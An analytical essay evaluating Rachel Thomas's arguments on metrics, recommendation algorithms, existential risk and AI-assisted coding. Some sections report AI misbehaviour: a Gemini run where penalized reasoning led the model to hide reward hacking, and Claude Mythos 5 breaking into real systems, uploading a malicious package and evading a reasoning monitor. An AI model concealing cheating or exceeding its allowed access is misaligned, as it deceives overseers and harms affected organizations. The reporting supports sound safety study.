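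The last principle is that tech companies gather many of their metrics in highly addictive environments, so people's clicks are poor evidence of what they would choose in a healthier setting. Thomas and Uminsky borrow a comparison from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who imagines a school cafeteria that keeps loading the next plate with sugar, fat and salt because children like them. They also cite a study of about 11,000 shopping websites that found 1,818 dark patterns (designs that mislead or obstruct users) on 1,254 sites, or 11%. Popular sites were more likely to have them. The study shows that manipulative design is common, but a misleading checkout page isn't necessarily addictive.

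### What later studies found about recommendations

Recommendation systems are the most important test because they use AI to optimize a metric for huge numbers of people. Thomas wrote in 2019 that Google's algorithm had contributed to radicalizing people into white supremacy. The preprint cites an audit by Ribeiro and colleagues, who found that many people who commented on milder YouTube channels later moved to more extreme ones. That is worrying, but it doesn't show that recommendations caused the move.

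Later studies have mostly found smaller effects. Chen and colleagues tracked Americans' browsing and reported in 2023 that YouTube rarely recommended extremist channels to people who didn't already subscribe to them. Most views of these channels came from a small group who already held strong racial and gender resentments. In experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, published in 2025, Liu and colleagues found that brief exposure to slanted recommendations had little effect on political opinions. In 2023, however, Haroon and colleagues found that YouTube recommended extreme and conspiratorial channels more often to automated accounts with a history of watching very right-wing videos. *Consensus or conflict?* (2026), a review of research on recommendation systems, found no evidence of a uniform effect on misinformation or radicalization.

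YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, so later audits tested a different system from the one Thomas had in mind. Her claim about radicalization could still be true of the years before 2019, but she stated it with more confidence than the evidence allowed.

Her broader point about proxies has held up better. In a 2025 study, Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement algorithm selected for people with the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm showed them more anger and more hostility toward political opponents, and users didn't prefer the political tweets it chose. What users say they want is also a proxy, though a better one in some respects. When the researchers ranked tweets that way, hostile content decreased, but the new ranking may have reinforced echo chambers.

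### Do the remedies work?

Thomas and Uminsky would keep metrics, but they recommend using several at once, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving a range of people, including those a system will affect most.

They support the first remedy with two examples from business. The law firm Clifford Chance stopped basing bonuses only on billable hours and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring and quality of work. SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications company, measured performance over three time horizons. They reason that several metrics are harder to game together, but they give no evidence that either company got better results.

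In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) explains when using several metrics should help. If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, then science, art and physical education don't count. Even a crude measure of those subjects would lower the rating of a school that neglected them. But extra metrics don't help if people can exploit them all in the same way. Testing more subjects doesn't stop students from cheating on tests, and it takes up more class time. The article also reasons from examples, so it offers a better theory of why the remedies should work but doesn't show how well they do. The Washington evaluations offer some support because they combined test scores with classroom observations, but those studies didn't compare the combination with test scores alone.

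This remedy also conflicts with how models are trained. Thomas and Uminsky advise against combining several metrics into one score. A manager can follow that advice when deciding whether to launch a product, but the training procedure they describe requires a single objective, J(θ). Developers who care about both watch time and satisfaction must therefore create a new target, either by deciding how much of one to trade for the other or by setting a minimum for one and maximizing the other.

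Another option is to optimize less. Manheim suggests setting a standard to meet instead of a number to maximize. Thomas and Uminsky mention a mathematical version, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, though they don't include it among their remedies. It picks at random from, say, the top tenth of a set of ordinary options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. With 1,000 typical videos, it would choose among the 100 with the longest watch times, so it would rarely pick a single abnormal video. This lowers the average score, and someone still has to make sure that the original set is safe.

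Manheim also discusses keeping metrics secret, which makes them harder to game but can seem unfair. Secrecy would conflict with Thomas's demand for actionable recourse, since people can't find out what would change a decision if the criteria are hidden. Computer security researchers distrust secrecy for other reasons. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept that hiding how a system works can make attacks harder, but warn that relying on secrecy creates a false sense of security and keeps out people who could find the flaws.

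For the second remedy, Thomas and Uminsky quote Chris Wiggins, the chief data scientist of the New York Times. He argues that companies need to hear from users because they can't foresee everything users will experience and so can't know which metrics would capture it. This is a strong argument for listening to people, but Manheim notes that human judgment takes time and that employees can game it by flattering whoever judges them.

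People may also defer to the number they are supposed to check. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), researchers gave teachers a suggested grade and told them it came from either a person or an algorithm. When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were about 22% further from the fair grade if they were told it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The stated source made no clear difference when the suggestion was too lenient.

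The third remedy has the least direct evidence. Thomas thinks most teachers could have predicted what would happen if schools judged them mainly on test scores, which seems right. She argues elsewhere that involving them is also a way to share power. But managers may not listen to people who predict a problem, and it may be difficult to tell whether they have. At the Stanford workshop, Thomas said that genuine inclusion is hard to measure, according to Mishra and colleagues.

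### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking increased by 26%, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who tracked only the terms would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without the reasoning visible during training, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty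 probably caused the change, though this was a small run and not part of any production model.

The model's written reasoning became a less useful measure of cheating when training put pressure on it. No person gamed the measure, so this is the kind of case that Thomas and Uminsky treat as secondary. Their advice to use several metrics still applies, since Google found the problem by comparing the model's words with its solutions. But several metrics aren't enough if training optimizes all of them. Google avoids penalizing what its models write in their reasoning so that the reasoning stays useful for catching cheating.

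Developers may be reducing the cheating itself. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Given Google's experience, how the testers detect cheating matters, because a count based on what models admit can fall while they cheat more.

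## How does she set these harms apart from existential risk, and is she right?

Thomas's clearest statement on the subject is *Thoughts on OpenAI, reinforcement learning, and killer robots* (July 2017), a short essay she wrote because people kept asking how fast.ai differed from OpenAI. Both were nonprofits that talked about opening AI up to more people, but she replied that they differed in almost everything else. OpenAI wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she described as a super-intelligent computer similar to a human brain, and to make sure that AI didn't wipe out humanity. Fast.ai wanted more people to use the narrower systems that already existed. Its students were trying to stop illegal deforestation, help Indian farmers qualify for crop insurance and monitor Parkinson's disease with wearable devices.

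In the essay, Thomas calls AGI "a very long-term goal". She says narrower systems already do harm by putting people out of work, widening inequality and copying human prejudice, as when Google Photos labeled Black people as gorillas. She also doubts that $1 billion for reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results, is money well spent without similar investment in those problems. She summed up reinforcement learning research at the time as teaching computers to beat Atari games.

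Thomas's case for putting present harms first depends heavily on AGI being distant, because a danger fifty years away is less urgent than one five years away. She doesn't say that AGI would be safe or that extinction is impossible. Her list of harms also includes mass unemployment caused by AI, which hadn't happened in 2017, so she too wanted to spend money on a problem before it fully arrived.

She seems to have written little about extinction since. Thomas's own site lists her 2023 essay on power as "The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power", which sounds like a reply to people who fear extinction. But she doesn't discuss extinction in the fast.ai version, now titled *AI and Power* (Thomas, 2023). In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, which fast.ai published that May, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) do address the subject. They think the greatest risks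 come from the people who control a technology, which is close to Thomas's view, but she didn't co-write the essay. Her most recent comment is a complaint in August 2026 that AI ethics often "focuses on theoretical questions over actual human suffering".

### Is AGI still a distant prospect?

Thomas's description of AGI as "very long-term" no longer fits. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the research priorities, and they had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That falls short of the AGI Thomas described. Reinforcement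 learning has also turned out to be practical, since OpenAI now uses it to train the models it releases.

Some harms that were once theoretical have also now occurred. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

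The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation. When researchers replayed parts of the exercise with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

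These incidents count as present harms because they harmed real organizations. They also resemble what people worried about existential risk had warned of, a capable system that keeps pursuing its task after anyone would want it to stop. They are still a long way from extinction. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence, and the attacks depended on a human mistake. But in 2026 it is hard to call misaligned AI purely theoretical.

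### Money, attention and the distraction claim

Thomas's argument about the $1 billion counts less against existential risk work than it seems to, because the money was for building AGI, and someone who fears extinction might object to that spending even more than she does. To show that existential risk work gets too much money, she would have to compare its funding with the funding for work on present harms, and she gives no figures for either. The $1 billion also came from private donors, who might not have spent it on unemployment or bias if OpenAI had never existed.

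The best argument for spending on existential risk is its scale. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Five percent of eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, or four million if the estimate is a hundred times too high.

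*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 magazine essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, compares this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. That is a weak reply to the calculation above, which has no infinities in it. Their better reply is that people would see the danger coming. Before an AI system could do without humans, it would need fully automated mines, chip factories, power plants and shipping, and people could intervene at each step. This is reassuring only if people act on warnings. Thomas's own example of Myanmar, where Facebook ignored warnings for years, is a reason to doubt that they will.

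Richards and colleagues go further than Thomas and argue that making extinction a global priority would draw attention away from present harms. Governments pass a limited number of laws a year, funders have limited budgets, and people take cues from each other about what to worry about. Rules written for one danger can also make another harder to address. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might help contain a rogue system, but it could make the industry less transparent and protect monopolies.

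This is plausible, but it needs evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the claim into steps: talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from real harms. Each step is open to doubt. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment in AI doesn't have to mean less attention to its harms.

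Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risk, while others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, or read nothing. The existential risk items raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about AI's capability to cause immediate harm didn't fall, and in one study it rose slightly. All groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

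In the second study, however, the existential risk items lowered ratings of how much immediate harms would matter. The drop was 0.42 points on a ten-point scale and narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third study found no such drop, so the earlier one may have been due to chance.

These experiments are good evidence of how a few headlines affect members of the public, but not of how they affect legislators and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, draws the same distinction and leaves the effects on funding and regulation open. The record after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 is mixed. That August, the Ford Foundation gave Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, its largest grant to the group up to then. The US executive order on AI in October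 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. Nobody knows what these institutions would have done without the warnings. There is little support so far for the claim that talk of extinction crowds out present harms, and Thomas's complaint about spending doesn't depend on that claim.

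### Where the two concerns meet

Thomas shares some fears with people who work on existential risk. In her 2017 essay she quotes Elon Musk's worry that an AI system could become an "immortal and superpowerful dictator". She found his worry hard to empathize with, but by August 2026 she was writing that the few billionaires in charge of the leading AI companies had never been so powerful. She worries about people having this power rather than a machine, but she and Musk both object to power that nobody else can check.

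Both groups also worry about systems that nobody can correct. In Arkansas, nurses could see that the algorithm was wrong but had no authority to overrule it. Anthropic's tests showed that its new software for monitoring models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled it. Thomas's remedies only partly apply to existential risk. An appeal comes after a bad decision, so it can't help if nobody survives. Contestability is more useful because developers build it in before anyone relies on the system.

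The metrics paper borrows from AI safety research. Its four types of Goodhart failure come partly from Scott Garrabrant, and the quantilizer comes from Jessica Taylor. Both did that work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk from AI. Thomas thinks the sort of theoretical question they were working on gets too much attention, but she found their ideas useful for explaining what goes wrong in schools and hospitals.

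Present harms might make a global catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI could worsen other existential risks. A country full of disinformation, for example, might handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. The paper leaves estimates of the likelihoods to later research. In response to a Nature editorial that dismissed talk of AI doomsday, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

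Caring about both these harms and existential risk still leaves some conflicts, including over who should have access to powerful AI. Fast.ai's purpose was to put powerful technology into more hands, and in August 2026 Thomas was still asking whether open source would be protected. Someone who thinks the next generation of models could be catastrophic in the wrong hands will want fewer people to have them, while someone who thinks the main danger is a few companies controlling AI will want more people to have them. More research on each problem won't settle that disagreement unless it also shows which danger is larger.

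### Is AI programming like gambling?

Thomas's 2026 essays are about what AI does to the people who use it. "Vibe coding" means having AI produce large amounts of complex code, often without intending anyone to read it. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026) compares it to playing a modern slot machine. A player who bets 20 cents and gets back 15 has lost 5 cents, but the machine signals a win. Gambling researchers call this a loss disguised as a win, and they call the absorbed state it encourages "dark flow". The name comes from psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's idea of flow, the pleasant concentration people feel when a task matches their skill and they can tell how well they are doing.

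Thomas thinks vibe coding imitates flow but lacks the conditions for it. The code piles up, which feels like winning, and the programmer may not find out for weeks that it has hidden bugs or is too complex to change. She quotes the developer Armin Ronacher, who spent two months building tools with Claude and then realized he hardly used many of them. The comparison to slot machines explains why a person might misjudge the results, but it can't show that the results are bad. Casinos set up slot machines so that players lose on average, but researchers have to measure whether programmers do.

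Her main measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. In its 2025 experiment, experienced developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. In birchtree.me's *The data has changed*, a blogger objects that the tools had changed by the time she wrote. He points out that the developers had used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and that METR didn't claim to show that AI fails to speed up most developers. His evidence is his own impression that AI now gets whole features right 90% of the time, which is the kind of self-assessment Thomas distrusts. But he agrees with her that writing code is only part of the job.

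Four weeks after her essay, METR (2026) said that developers were probably getting more of a speedup than in early 2025. It called its new data very weak evidence for the size of the change, partly because it had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. Thomas's point about self-assessment has held up better than the 19% figure. In a survey that May, METR (2026) found that people typically reported working three times as fast with AI, but its own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group. METR suspects that this is because the staff know about the earlier gap between perception and reality.

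Better data came later in the year, when He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered them to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The number per developer rose by about 12% when developers started using AI and kept growing as they used it more, and the company nearly reached its target in the tenth month. The extra pull requests weren't just smaller pieces of the same work, and developers didn't have to undo or fix them more often.

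That is hard to reconcile with the idea that programmers only feel productive. The developers chose when to adopt AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, and the company was an unusually favorable place to try it. The target also didn't capture the harm to code review. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, automated review overtook human review, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. This is a good example of Thomas's argument about metrics, because a manager who looked only at pull requests would have seen the gain but not the loss of human checking.

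In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether the extra code developers write with AI leads to more software being released and used. They used data on more than 100,000 developers and matched each one who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all three kinds of tool they studied, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers saved 180% more changes to their code but worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. App stores had more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise.

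The researchers explain the pattern with weak links. If a release needs both code and human review, writing the code ten times faster doesn't speed up the review. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer blames ways of working that companies designed before AI, so the gap could shrink as they reorganize. The app store figures fit Thomas's picture of people building things that nobody uses, although users may also need time to find new apps. A 30% rise in releases is still a real gain. Thomas was right that the amount of code exaggerates what people achieve, but wrong to suggest, from one early study, that AI was slowing them down.

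Thomas also warned readers not to plan their careers around forecasts from AI researchers and executives. Her examples include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would replace radiologists by 2021 and Dario Amodei's prediction that it would write 90% of code by late 2025. At the company He and colleagues studied, Amodei's forecast was only a few months early, since AI was writing about 90% of pull requests by April 2026. Her list omits forecasts that were too cautious, such as her own about AGI, and her optimism in 2017, when she wrote that algorithms already diagnosed cancer more accurately than radiologists and that self-driving cars would drastically reduce traffic deaths.

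### Why she went back

In the August essay, Thomas explains why she returned to a field that her friends increasingly hate. She agrees with most of their complaints. Students hand in essays they didn't write, volunteers who maintain open-source software are flooded with poor AI-generated code, and Los Angeles schools wasted $3 million on an AI product whose founder was later charged with fraud. She had left in 2023 because she was burnt out from opposing companies with far more money and power. But she thinks that AI is useful despite the hype, and that the biggest companies have made their version of it look like the only possible one.

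Her alternative is the work of Answer.AI, which *A new old kind of R&D lab* (2023) introduced as an R&D lab in the tradition of Thomas Edison's. Fast.ai joined it in November 2024, as Howard announced in *A New Chapter for fast.ai* (2024). The company's product, SolveIt, lets people edit the AI's responses and decide for themselves what to do next. It is named after George Pólya's 1945 book *How to Solve It*, which divides problem-solving into understanding the problem, making a plan, carrying it out and looking back. Thomas argues that a chatbot that jumps straight to the answer deprives people of the understanding they need to judge that answer and leaves them less prepared for the next problem.

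The argument is sensible and follows from her earlier work on augmented machine learning, but it is also an argument for her employer's product, SolveIt. She says openly that she works there, but she doesn't compare SolveIt users with users of an ordinary chatbot, so readers can't tell whether SolveIt users learn more or solve problems better. The company's launch post, *Launching Solveit, the antidote to AI fatigue* (2025), relies on staff and hundreds of users who say it changed their lives, though Thomas warned readers almost four months later that "individuals are terrible judges of their own productivity".
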